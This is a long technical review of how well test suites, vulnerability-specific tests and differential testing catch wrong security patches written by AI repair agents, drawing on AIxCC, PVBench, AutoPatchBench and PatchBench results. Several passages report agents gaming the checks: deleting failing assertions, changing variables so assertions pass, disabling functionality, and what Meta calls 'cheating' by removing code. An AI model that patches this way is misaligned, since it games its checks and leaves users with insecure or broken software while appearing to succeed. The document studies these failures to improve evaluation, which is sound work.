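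Suppose a program has 100 features and 10,000 tests, and each test would catch the loss of exactly one feature. If the tests were spread at random, each feature would have about 100 of them, and the chance that a particular feature had none would be practically zero. But suppose the developers wrote all the tests for 80 of the features. Averaged over all 100 features, the chance that a randomly chosen test catches the loss of a feature is still 1 in 100, yet a patch that disables one of the other 20 always passes. If vulnerabilities are equally likely in every feature, the suite misses 20% of patches that disable the vulnerable feature, and another 10,000 tests for the same 80 features would not change that.

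More generally, for a given average *p*, uneven testing always makes misses more common, because extra tests for a well-tested feature only reduce a chance of a miss that is already tiny. Tests in a group also tend to share weaknesses. If they all use the same script, which checks only the exit code, they all miss the same patches.

Vulnerable code is also probably tested less than average. A test with a 100-byte label might have exposed the parser's overflow years earlier, at least if the developers had run it with a sanitizer. Flaws that remain undetected until a fuzzer finds them are therefore more likely to be in code with few tests, or with tests that use only typical values.

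Developers do not always add a missing test after a vulnerability is found. *A Match Made in Heaven?* (2025), which matches vulnerabilities with the tests that exercise them, gives the example of CVE-2010-0684 in the messaging software ActiveMQ. The developers fixed it in three commits, none of which added a test.

A disabling patch is more likely to get through the suite when a repair agent can see the test results and try again. If the suite misses 10% of disabling patches and an agent tries three different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With 20 tries it is 88%. This can happen without the agent intending it, because the agent only has to stop at the first patch that passes.

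### Test suites and patch quality in early repair tools

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how the tests given to a repair tool affect the quality of its patches. The study used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one, with six to nine tests based on the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other, with a similar number of tests that together ran every branch of a model solution.

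The experiment had three steps:

1. Take a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructor's tests, keeping the same ratio of passing to failing ones.
2. Let GenProg or TrpAutoRepair, another name for RSRepair, look for a patch that passes them all. Repeat this 20 times.
3. Run each successful patch on the generated tests, which the tool had not used.

The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the generated tests. Patches found with more of the instructor's tests did better. This effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was not large. When a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix something.

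Smith and colleagues also swapped the two suites, using the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate the patches. These patches did much worse, even though the generated tests covered every branch of the model solution. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructor's tests may have been harder to pass. Still, it suggests that full branch coverage doesn't guarantee that a suite will catch wrong patches.

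The programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and a quarter of an instructor's suite was only two or three tests. Motwani, Brun and colleagues, who later studied repair tools on real defects in large projects, note that the earlier study used suite size as a stand-in for coverage and didn't control for other factors. The earlier study is good evidence that more tests help, but it doesn't show how much they would help in a large C library with a modern agent.

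### Existing suites and security fixes

One could measure directly how well existing suites cover security fixes by counting how many of the lines changed by the fixes the old tests run. Such measurements seem to be scarce, and they would establish only part of the first condition.

The closest evidence is that existing suites seldom reject patches. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, researchers had three Claude models each patch 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. The existing suites rejected three of the patches by the oldest model, Sonnet 4.0, and six by each of the newer ones, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The tests that the projects' developers had added with their own fixes rejected far more.

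The pass rates overstate how good the patches were. They include patches that didn't stop the PoC, and a patch that changes nothing passes every test that passed before. With Sonnet 4.0, 22% of the patches didn't stop the PoC. So many patches failed the developers' tests that the old suites probably missed a good deal of wrong behaviour, including incomplete fixes and lost functionality. A high pass rate on those suites is therefore weak evidence that the patches rarely removed anything.

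### Functional tests and accuracy in the AIxCC final

The 2025 AIxCC final used more than existing test suites to check patches. Its rules required at least one functional test for every challenge. The tests could include all of the project's public tests and others that the organisers had written for the challenge. Teams didn't always get a standard way to run them, which is probably what Trail of Bits meant when it said challenges came with tests "in many cases". Teams could not make a patch pass by editing the tests, and the organisers reviewed patches again after the round.

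According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the final had 70 known vulnerabilities, of which the teams found 54 and patched 43. The later analysis by Zhang and colleagues counts 63 vulnerabilities in the 48 scored challenges. It also reports how accurate each team's patches were, leaving out duplicates:

| Team | Patches counted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
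| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

The teams had a reason to be careful, since wrong submissions reduced their scores. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two challenges, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to strategy, not to consistently poor repairs. The other five teams got 65 of 79 patches right, or 82%. Some of the incorrect patches may have failed the automatic checks, so these figures don't show how many wrong patches passed the tests.

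All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The more accurate systems tended to use several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model review the result.

The clearest sign that functional tests matter comes from *PatchIsland*, the repair system that Team Atlanta used. After the competition, its developers reviewed its 42 submitted patches and compared the flaws that the organisers had planted on purpose with unintended ones, which the organisers had introduced by accident or which were already in the project.

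| | Planted flaws | Unintended flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the system's checks | 28 | 14 |
| Wrong patches among them | 1 | 10 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The developers attribute it to the lack of functional tests for the unintended flaws. That is plausible, though unintended flaws might also have been harder to repair.

One of the wrong patches was in Java code that converts JSON into an object. The parser could crash by reading outside an array. The patch stopped the crash by catching the exception and returning `null`, but it did not fix the parser. If a valid document triggered the exception, the caller would get `null` instead of the document's data.

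During development, the PatchIsland team noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early. These patches often passed in projects with few functional tests. PatchIsland submits the first patch that passes its checks, so running all the agents at once would have favored the fastest, least careful ones. The team therefore prioritized agents that had produced correct patches more often.

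### Wrong patches that passed the tests

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Claude Code and MultiRetrieval gives a better idea of which patches pass the tests. Each agent had three runs at each of the 63 vulnerabilities, with up to three patches per run. Two experts reviewed every patch that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests.

They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (37.7%), and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%). The remaining 33 and 31 match the numbers of vulnerabilities the agents repaired, so the study seems to have counted each vulnerability once and credited the agent if any run succeeded. The share of wrong patches in a single run may therefore have been higher. The review took about a person-week for each agent, while the models cost only $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

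The experts found misidentified root causes, incomplete fixes, new bugs, mistakes from a lack of specialist knowledge, and altered functionality. Zhang and colleagues name ten vulnerabilities as examples of altered functionality. In each, a patch stopped the crash but changed the program's behaviour in a way the functional tests didn't cover. Four of the ten are in Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic.

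Another example is in the image library libavif. Some image formats store brightness and colour separately, and the library converts these into red, green and blue. The conversion uses neighbouring pixels, and the patch handled them incorrectly, so colours at the edges came out wrong. A test that checked only the image's size would pass, and so might one that compared the colours but allowed a small average error.

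The patch for Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives, is even easier to miss. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker could use one to reach files outside the folder where the archive is unpacked. The patch replaced relative links such as `../logo.png` with full paths, when the library should have checked where each link led and left the link unchanged.

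A test that unpacked an archive and opened a file through a link would still pass, because the full path leads to the same file. To catch the patch, the test would have to compare the link's text or move the unpacked folder before opening the file. With or without these checks, the test would run the changed code with an affected input, so coverage would not reveal the problem.

In early 2026, members of Team Atlanta repeated the experiment with ten combinations of agents and newer models, as they describe in Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The best combination correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. But roughly 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, depending on the combination. The team sorted the 145 wrong patches, some of them into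 more than one category:

| Problem | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality altered or broken | 55 | A correct check for a null pointer, plus an early return that skips later work |
| Symptom patched instead of the cause | 38 | A larger buffer instead of a correction to an off-by-one error |
| Guard too weak or missing | 28 | A size check that still allows huge allocations |
| Wrong function or type | 15 | Trusting a packet length that the attacker controls |
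| Wrong security strategy | 15 | Allowing some protocols for JNDI lookups in Log4j instead of disabling the lookups |
| Controversial | 4 | Reviewers disagreed about whether the patch was correct |

Altered functionality was the most common problem, affecting 55 of the 145 wrong patches (38%). The best and weakest combinations each had between 55 and 60 patches that passed the checks. If the other combinations were similar, about one in ten passing patches altered or broke some functionality.

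### Why these shares are not a miss rate

None of these totals measures how often tests miss disabling patches, because they also include patches that address the wrong root cause or fix the flaw incompletely, and many of those disable nothing. The Log4j patches in the table were wrong because they disabled too little.

The category for altered functionality doesn't match disabling patches exactly either. Zhang and colleagues count the iteration limits in PDFBox as wrong root causes, although a limit can cut off a long, valid document. A patch to the network proxy shadowsocks-libev added a `break` that made part of the encoding code unreachable, and they count this as a new bug. Conversely, if a correct null check already stops the crash, an unnecessary early return next to it is a separate mistake, so the patch isn't a disabling patch.

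Even perfect categories would leave a problem with the denominator. The experts' figures are shares of the patches that passed. A miss rate is the share of all disabling patches that pass, including in the total those that the tests reject. The two can differ greatly, as in this invented example with 100 patches from each of two agents:

| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches, all of which pass | 95 | 50 |
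| Disabling patches | 5 | 50 |
| Disabling patches that pass | 5 | 10 |
| Share of passing patches that disable something | 5% | 17% |
| Share of disabling patches that the tests miss | 100% | 20% |

The careful agent's results look better, even though the tests caught none of its disabling patches. Calculating the miss rate requires knowing how many disabling patches the tests rejected. Team Atlanta's agents received the error messages and could try again, so a rejected disabling patch might never appear in the final results.

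A more direct method is to disable functionality on purpose and see whether the tests fail. Huang and colleagues did something similar to evaluate Talos. They switched off functions one at a time, and tests of the main features usually still passed. A full regression suite would probably catch more of these losses because it also covers minor features. But Huang and colleagues didn't select functions for containing vulnerabilities, and if vulnerable code has fewer tests than average, a suite would catch fewer of the losses that security patches cause.

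## Tests written for the particular vulnerability

Existing test suites are probably weakest in the code where vulnerabilities occur, but developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test for it. Researchers can run that test on other patches for the same vulnerability. The test records how the developers wanted the program to handle the crashing input, so researchers don't have to work that out again.

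### From a PoC to a PoC+ test

A PoC shows only whether the program still crashes. A PoC+ test runs the same input, or a similar one, and compares the result with what the developers want. Yu and colleagues, who introduced the term "PoC+", sort the tests in their benchmark, PVBench, into three kinds.

Checking output works well for programs that read a file and print something. The Exiv2 test runs the program on the 225-byte video file and compares its exit code, error message and printed text with stored copies. The libxml2 project keeps the schema that triggers the crash in one file and the expected error in another.

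Intermediate checking suits libraries, for which the PoC is a short program that calls one library function after another. The HDF5 PoC selects part of a data space, removes the dimensions and then asks for the selected blocks, which used to crash. The PoC+ test makes the same calls and checks the result of each one:

```c
ret = H5Sset_extent_none(space_id);
CHECK(ret, FAIL, "...");      /* this call must succeed */
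ret = H5Sget_select_hyper_blocklist(space_id, ...);
VERIFY(ret, FAIL, "...");     /* this call must fail */
```

The first check helps catch patches that disable functionality. If a patch stopped HDF5 from removing the dimensions at all, the PoC would no longer crash, but the test would fail at that check.

Self-checking tests suit interpreters because the PoC is a script in the interpreted language and can contain its own checks. The CPython test calls `sys.remote_exec` twice, with `None` and then with `123` as the second argument, and passes only if Python raises a `TypeError` both times. The second call, which is not in the PoC, catches a patch that rejects only `None`.

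Yu and colleagues assign each project to one kind of checking. Output checking covers 11 projects with 110 vulnerabilities, self checking 5 projects with 72, and intermediate checking 4 projects with 27.

To write an output check, developers usually run the repaired program on the PoC and save what it prints. PHP, LLVM and three other projects have scripts for this. The saved output includes even details that the developers may not care about, such as the wording of an error message.

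The record parser shows what such a test can and can't catch. Suppose the developers add the length check for labels and a test that the parser refuses the 200-byte label. Suppose also that the file format doesn't specify whether to refuse an over-long label or shorten it.

| Patch | Is it correct? | PoC replay | Test that the parser refuses the 200-byte label | Same test plus a 20-byte label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
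| Refuse labels over 64 bytes | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cut labels to 64 bytes | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Delete the label type | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refuse all records over 64 bytes | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exit at the start | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The test with the 200-byte label rejects one correct patch and accepts two disabling ones. When the correct response to the PoC is to refuse it, a patch that also refuses valid inputs gives the same response. The CPython test has this gap too, because a patch that made `sys.remote_exec` raise a `TypeError` on every call would pass it. PoC+ tests are therefore best at catching disabling patches when the crashing input is valid, as in the PHP `range()` case. When it is invalid, the developers also have to include some benign inputs.

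### PVBench

PVBench contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source C and C++ projects. Yu and colleagues reviewed ten years of reports and kept a vulnerability only if they could reproduce it, the developers had written a PoC+ test, and the fix left the program's set of functions unchanged. The last requirement would exclude a fix like Log4j 2.16.0, which deliberately removed a feature.

Yu and colleagues tested three repair systems that use language models: PatchAgent and San2Patch, which specialise in vulnerabilities, and SWE-agent, a general coding agent. Each system made five attempts at every vulnerability with GPT-4.1 and five with Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of 1,045 attempts per combination of system and model. They ran the PoC+ tests only on patches that passed the basic tests, which were the PoC and the project's existing test suite.

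| System and model | Attempts that passed the basic tests | Of these, failed the PoC+ tests | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42.0% |
| All | 2,952 | 1,250 | 42.3% |

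PatchAgent with Sonnet 4 passed the basic tests almost six times as often as SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, but about the same share of each system's passing patches then failed the tests written for the particular vulnerability. A system's success rate on the basic tests was therefore a poor predictor of whether a passing patch was good.

The vulnerability seems to have mattered more than the system. For 65 of the 209 vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the PoC+ tests. For 59, every patch that passed the basic tests failed the PoC+ tests. For another 71, some of these patches passed the PoC+ tests and others failed. For the remaining 14, no patch passed even the basic tests.

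The 59 are hard to interpret because the totals fit two explanations. The systems may have repeated the same mistake, such as adding a null check at the crash site, or a test may have required something no agent could have guessed, such as the exact text of a new error message.

### Failures that removed valid behaviour

Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 failed patches with the developers' fixes and put each into one of three categories:

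| Category | What the patch did | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Specification violation | Changed the right code but broke a documented or established rule | 680 (54%) |
| Incorrect root cause | Changed a different function from the developers' fix | 515 (41%) |
| Poor code practice | Changed the right code within the specification, but did it badly | 55 (4%) |

None of these categories separately counts patches that reject or drop valid behaviour. The closest is specification violations, which includes the PHP `range()` patch and makes up 23% of all the patches that passed the basic tests. But this category also includes patches that return the wrong value or refuse an invalid input in the wrong way, and those may not disable any functionality.

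The other categories can contain disabling patches too. One such patch is for PHP code that reads XML and has separate branches for existing and missing elements. The vulnerable version used the element before choosing a branch, so it crashed if the element was missing. The correct fix moves that use into the branch for existing elements. The generated patch immediately returns an error value if the element is missing, so the branch for missing elements never runs. Yu and colleagues count this patch as poor code practice, but it probably disables functionality, because the program was meant to handle missing elements.

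Conversely, the patch they give as an example of an incorrect root cause doesn't seem to disable any functionality. The patch is for the Python bug with the missing `_fields` attribute, and it raises an error in the general function where the crash occurred. The developers' fix raises an error earlier, but both prevent Python from creating the invalid object.

The true number of disabling patches among the 1,250 could therefore be higher or lower than 680. Finding it would require checking, for each patch, whether the program now mishandles an input it should accept.

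### Patches that passed the PoC+ tests

Yu and colleagues also reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed every check. They judged 1,266 (74%) equivalent to the developers' fix, meaning that they changed the same function, used the same logic and needed no more time or memory. Another 264 (16%) worked correctly but were slower or harder to understand.

The remaining 172 (10%) got around a check instead of fixing the flaw, and Yu and colleagues consider them incorrect. Some made a buffer much larger without correcting the index that ran past its end. Others deleted a failing assertion, or changed a variable just before the assertion so that it would pass. An attacker might still overrun the larger buffer with a longer input, and a program without the assertion keeps running in a state its developers thought impossible.

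### The gap in newer models

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, an October 2026 paper from Northwestern University, also tests a newer model. Its dataset has 112 bugs from 84 projects, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. Each bug comes with a test from the developers' fix, and the evaluator adds this test to the old suite after the agent has finished. A bug could enter the dataset only if the developers' patch passed every stage.

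| Model | Bugs for which the patch stopped the PoC | Bugs for which it passed the developers' tests | PoC stopped but developers' tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

The gap between the share of patches that stopped the PoC and the share that also passed the developers' tests shrank from 33.9 percentage points with Sonnet 4.0 to 29.5 with Opus 4.7, after widening slightly with Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.7, 33 patches, about a third of those that stopped the PoC, still failed the developers' tests. Only six of its patches failed the old suites, so at least 27 of the 33 probably passed the usual automatic check. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap with different checks. In their study, 83.1% of patches stopped the PoC, but agents solved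 only 45.3% of the tasks.

The Northwestern study's results are consistent with PVBench's, but the two studies aren't fully independent. Wenxuan Shi and Xinyu Xing worked on both, and all ten of the Northwestern study's C and C++ projects also appear in PVBench, so the new evidence comes from its Go and Rust bugs. With Sonnet 4.0, 43 of the 62 Go patches stopped the PoC and 26 passed the developers' tests. For Rust, the figures were 21 and 14 out of 25. The gap was widest in C and C++, where 23 of 25 patches stopped the PoC and 9 passed the tests.

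In Go, showing the agent the PoC helped it stop the PoC much more than it helped it pass the developers' tests. When Sonnet 4.0 could read the PoCs, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The Go PoCs are readable programs that call the vulnerable function. In C and C++, where most PoCs were files fed to a program, neither number changed.

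The paper doesn't sort the failures by cause. Some of Opus 4.7's 33 patches may have disabled functionality, others may have left the flaw exploitable with a slightly different input, and a few may have been correct but failed the tests.

### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

A test covers only the inputs that its author chose. A reviewer can instead read the whole patch and look for changes in behaviour. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises a large study of this kind, published in August. The company sells a password manager and other security products and used the study to launch its new research group, so it had a commercial interest in attracting attention.

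The study had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities from the spring of 2026, including Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that prompted the killswitch proposal. The researchers chose recent vulnerabilities so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, and complex ones whose fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. For each vulnerability, each model made 20 attempts with every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working, for a total of 540. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

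In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used the developers' patch as the baseline for a complete and correct fix when grading the remaining 6,080 patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two results.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
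| Fixed the flaw but changed behaviour wrongly | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Among the patches that fixed the flaw without adding another, about 44% changed something they shouldn't have. 1Password gives three examples. Some patches rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, which disables functionality. Some subtly altered how the program parsed expressions, which disables functionality if an expression that used to work no longer does. Others replaced an allowlist, which accepts only the values on it, with a denylist, which accepts everything except the values on it. This change usually lets more through.

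The 20.1% therefore includes changes that removed no functionality and excludes any patch that disabled a feature without fixing the flaw, so it is not the share of disabling patches.

For one vulnerability, in the Java framework Spring AI, the better fix may have removed more functionality than the poor ones. User input could reach an unsafe evaluator, which runs expressions as code. Both models often put escape characters in front of selected symbols in the input, which stops the known attack but leaves the evaluator in place for other inputs. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. The restricted evaluator presumably supports fewer kinds of expression, much as fixing Log4j required removing lookups in messages.

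The grading is the study's main weakness. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the paper's finding that the automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. It also reports that 248 of 783 patches for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, which the graders caught in only 24. The developers' first patch, which the graders used as their baseline, contained the same error. These mistakes concern new flaws rather than lost functionality, but the same graders judged both, so the true share of patches that changed behaviour could be well above or below 20.1%.

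Six vulnerabilities is also a small sample. Each one accounts for up to 1,080 of the patches, and success varied widely between them, so another six might have given quite different averages. The averages depend on the mix of prompts too, since only 15% of patches were fully successful when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix, compared with 31% when all the information was correct. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the study left out stronger models available at the time, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

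The study is good evidence that a patch can fix a flaw and still change the program in ways nobody asked for, but weak evidence of how often current agents write such patches.

### Missing tests and tests that are too strict

Developers' tests aren't always available. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) describes planning to use maintainers' tests for CVE-Bench, a set of 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, and finding that many of the fixes had none. PVBench and the Northwestern study left out vulnerabilities whose fixes had no tests. The Northwestern paper acknowledges that this probably favours well-maintained projects, and its pass rates may not apply to others.

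Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write the missing tests from the security advisory, the vulnerable code and the maintainers' fix. He checked that each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. Five models then tried to fix each vulnerability with three different prompts, for a total of 60 runs per model.

He later found that five of the security tests rejected valid alternative fixes. After he corrected them, each model's success rate rose by three to seven percentage points, or about two to four runs. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the best one still succeeded in only half of its runs, but some differences between models became statistically significant.

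His original check couldn't have revealed the problem, because running a test on the maintainers' fix shows only that the test accepts one correct patch. In the parser example, the test with the 200-byte label passes this check but still rejects the patch that shortens labels. A better check would also run the test on a correct patch that works differently. *CWE-bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, warns that overly strict tests, like overly weak ones, can mislead people choosing an agent.

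Gatti Pinheiro's tests came from a model, and maintainers may write better ones. The Northwestern paper addresses the objection by using only tests from the developers' own fixes and leaving out fixes whose tests add little. It acknowledges that some tests may still be too narrow, and treats a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intent, not as proof that it is correct. Yu and colleagues defend PVBench's tests by pointing out that 74% of the patches that passed were equivalent to the developers' fixes, which addresses the worry that the tests accept bad patches. Finding out whether the tests reject good patches would require looking for correct ones among the 1,250 failures, and none of the three categories for those failures covers correct patches.

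The scoring script can also reject a correct patch before the test runs. In Fiber, a web framework for Go, an agent fixed the flaw correctly and then updated an existing test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the script tried to add their version, the edits conflicted, and it recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. The Northwestern researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

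Researchers disagree about what a pass rate on developers' tests means. Yu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the share of correct patches, which assumes the tests never reject a correct patch. The Northwestern paper recommends reading it as a lower bound, which assumes they never accept a wrong one. The 172 patches that got around a check in PVBench show that tests can accept wrong patches, and Gatti Pinheiro's correction casts doubt on the assumption that they never reject correct ones. The pass rate is better understood as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

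## Comparing what the program does before and after the patch

A test needs an expected result, and for most inputs nobody has written one down. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem. Differential testing avoids much of this problem by running a second program on the same input and treating its behaviour as the expected result. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) used it on C compilers. He generated random C programs and treated any difference between the compilers' results as a possible bug. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe engineers at Google running two versions of the same software in this way.

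The method suits security patches because a fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs, and nobody has to specify what the program should do with each one. If a patch to the record parser deletes the label type, the first short label from the fuzzer reveals the loss, even if the developers never wrote a test with a label. The result depends on which program is the standard and which part of its behaviour the script compares.

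### The unpatched program or a repaired one

The patched program can be compared with either the vulnerable program or a version with a reference patch. For example, a reference patch might make the parser reject labels over 64 bytes, even though the file format doesn't specify whether to reject or shorten them.

| Candidate patch | Against the unpatched parser, on benign inputs | Against the reference-patched parser, on all inputs |
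|---|---|---|
| Refuse labels over 64 bytes | Same | Same |
| Cut labels to 64 bytes | Same | Differs on long labels |
| Refuse labels over 128 bytes | Same | Still overruns the buffer on a 100-byte label |
| Delete the label type | Differs on short labels | Differs on short labels |
| Refuse all records over 64 bytes | Differs on large images | Differs on large images |

Comparing against either the unpatched parser or the reference-patched parser reveals the two disabling patches. The unpatched parser can't show how long labels should be handled, because it only crashes on them. The reference-patched parser can, but comparing against it also flags the patch that shortens labels, even though that patch is correct.

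The unpatched program is always available, whereas a reference patch exists only once somebody has fixed the flaw. Benchmarks can therefore use a reference patch, but a developer checking a new patch usually can't.

The unpatched program can also behave incorrectly without crashing. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled code then read an ordinary value as if it were an array.

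The developers corrected the compiler, while an agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value is an array. If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes this check, and mruby treats it as the whole list of arguments. The program doesn't crash, but it computes with the wrong values. The unpatched program makes the same mistake, so on this input the agent's patch would pass a comparison with it and the developers' fix would fail. Comparing with the developers' version instead would reverse both results.

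### AutoPatchBench and function state

Meta released AutoPatchBench in 2025 with 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, all from the ARVO collection. The data files described in Meta's *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark* contain slightly more, 142. The benchmark compares the program's internal state with that of a version containing the developers' fix:

1. Build the patched program and replay the PoC.
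2. Fuzz the patched program for ten minutes with the harness that originally found the flaw.
3. Choose a place to compare. The model and the developers may have changed different functions, so the script lists the chains of calls that lead to each and finds the lowest function that the chains share.
4. Run both versions on inputs from fuzzing. In the function just above the shared one, use a debugger to record the arguments, return values and local variables, and compare them.

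Some values differ for harmless reasons, so the script runs each input three times and ignores anything that varies between runs. It also ignores fields whose names contain "build" or "time", because build identifiers had caused false alarms, so it would miss a real change to a field called `timeout`. If the analysis times out on both versions, the script counts them as equivalent.

Meta tried the benchmark on 113 of the simpler cases, using a basic patch generator with several language models. The generator gave the model the functions in the crash report and prompted it to rewrite one of them. In around 60% of cases, this produced a patch that built and stopped the PoC, but only 5% to 11% of cases also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the added checks reduced the success rate from 61.1% to 5.3%. These models and this generator are far weaker than current agents,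 so the figures are more useful for judging the checks than for estimating what AI can repair today.

To find out whether the comparison was right, security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived fuzzing:

| | Comparison passed | Comparison failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted the patch | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected the patch | 7 | 32 |

The comparison rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches (82%), but 7 of the 12 patches it passed were wrong. One likely reason is that in a number of cases the PoC never reached the point in the reference version where the debugger was meant to stop, so there were no states to compare. The comparison rejected none of the five correct patches, but with so few, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 45%.

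The table doesn't separate disabling patches from other wrong ones, but Meta reports that the models sometimes "cheated" by changing or removing code so that the crash could not occur. They did this more often when they tried again within the same conversation. The verification caught most of these patches. Meta suggests letting the model answer that it cannot fix the flaw, although this might lower its success rate.

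Shen and colleagues object that comparing function state may reject good patches, because two programs with equivalent behaviour can have different intermediate states. Suppose the reference patch returns `ERR_REFUSED` for an over-long label, another patch returns `ERR_TOO_LONG`, and the calling function skips the record in either case. Both patches produce the same finished documents, but the caller's error-code variable holds a different value in each. Meta's script compares states one level above the changed code, which hides some of these differences, but it would still detect this one.

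### How PatchBench selects its tasks

PatchBench, Shen and colleagues' own benchmark, compares what the program produces. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects and is also based on ARVO. The example of the deleted nDPI block comes from PatchBench.

PatchBench selects flaws that are hard to locate. A sanitizer report lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, known as the crash stack, and agents tend to patch one of them. PatchBench includes a flaw only if the developers fixed it outside those functions. It also requires that the set of functions on the crash stack, *C*, differ enough from the set running when the program first reaches the fixed code, *P*. Their overlap, |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*P* ∪ *C*|, must be at most one half. If each set has four functions and they share three, the overlap is 3/5, so the benchmark excludes the task.

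Models may also have seen the original fixes in training. On an older benchmark, SEC-bench, about a quarter of the patches by three agents closely resembled the developers' own. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. There, at most 1.4% of each agent's patches closely resembled the developers' fixes.

They then prepared each reference patch by hand. They dropped the task if the developers' fix missed the cause of the flaw, and they removed any unrelated changes from the fix. Removing these changes makes the reference a better standard, because an unrelated change in it would make every correct patch look different.

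### Generating the inputs and comparing the output

PatchBench obtains its inputs in three steps:

1. A directed fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the program up to some branch, and then takes another direction. It runs for ten minutes.
2. An ordinary fuzzer explores the program more widely for another ten minutes.
3. A script runs every input on the vulnerable program and on the reference-patched one. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program form the crashing set. Inputs that crash neither form the benign set.

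The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, while the ordinary one found 4. The directed fuzzer also produces benign inputs that exercise code near the flaw, where a patch is most likely to have changed the program's behavior.

An agent solves a task if its patched program runs without a sanitizer error on every input in the crashing and benign sets, produces the same output as the reference-patched program on every benign input, and passes every unit test that the reference-patched program passes.

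Shen and colleagues compared output by changing each harness to record what the program produces, such as decoded values, parsed objects or the contents of files. They ran the reference-patched program three times and discarded inputs whose results varied between runs.

Random inputs can make this comparison meaningless. RDKit, a chemistry library, rejects raw random bytes as malformed, so a patch that refused every file would match the reference perfectly. For such projects, a script wraps the random bytes in the smallest file the parser will accept.

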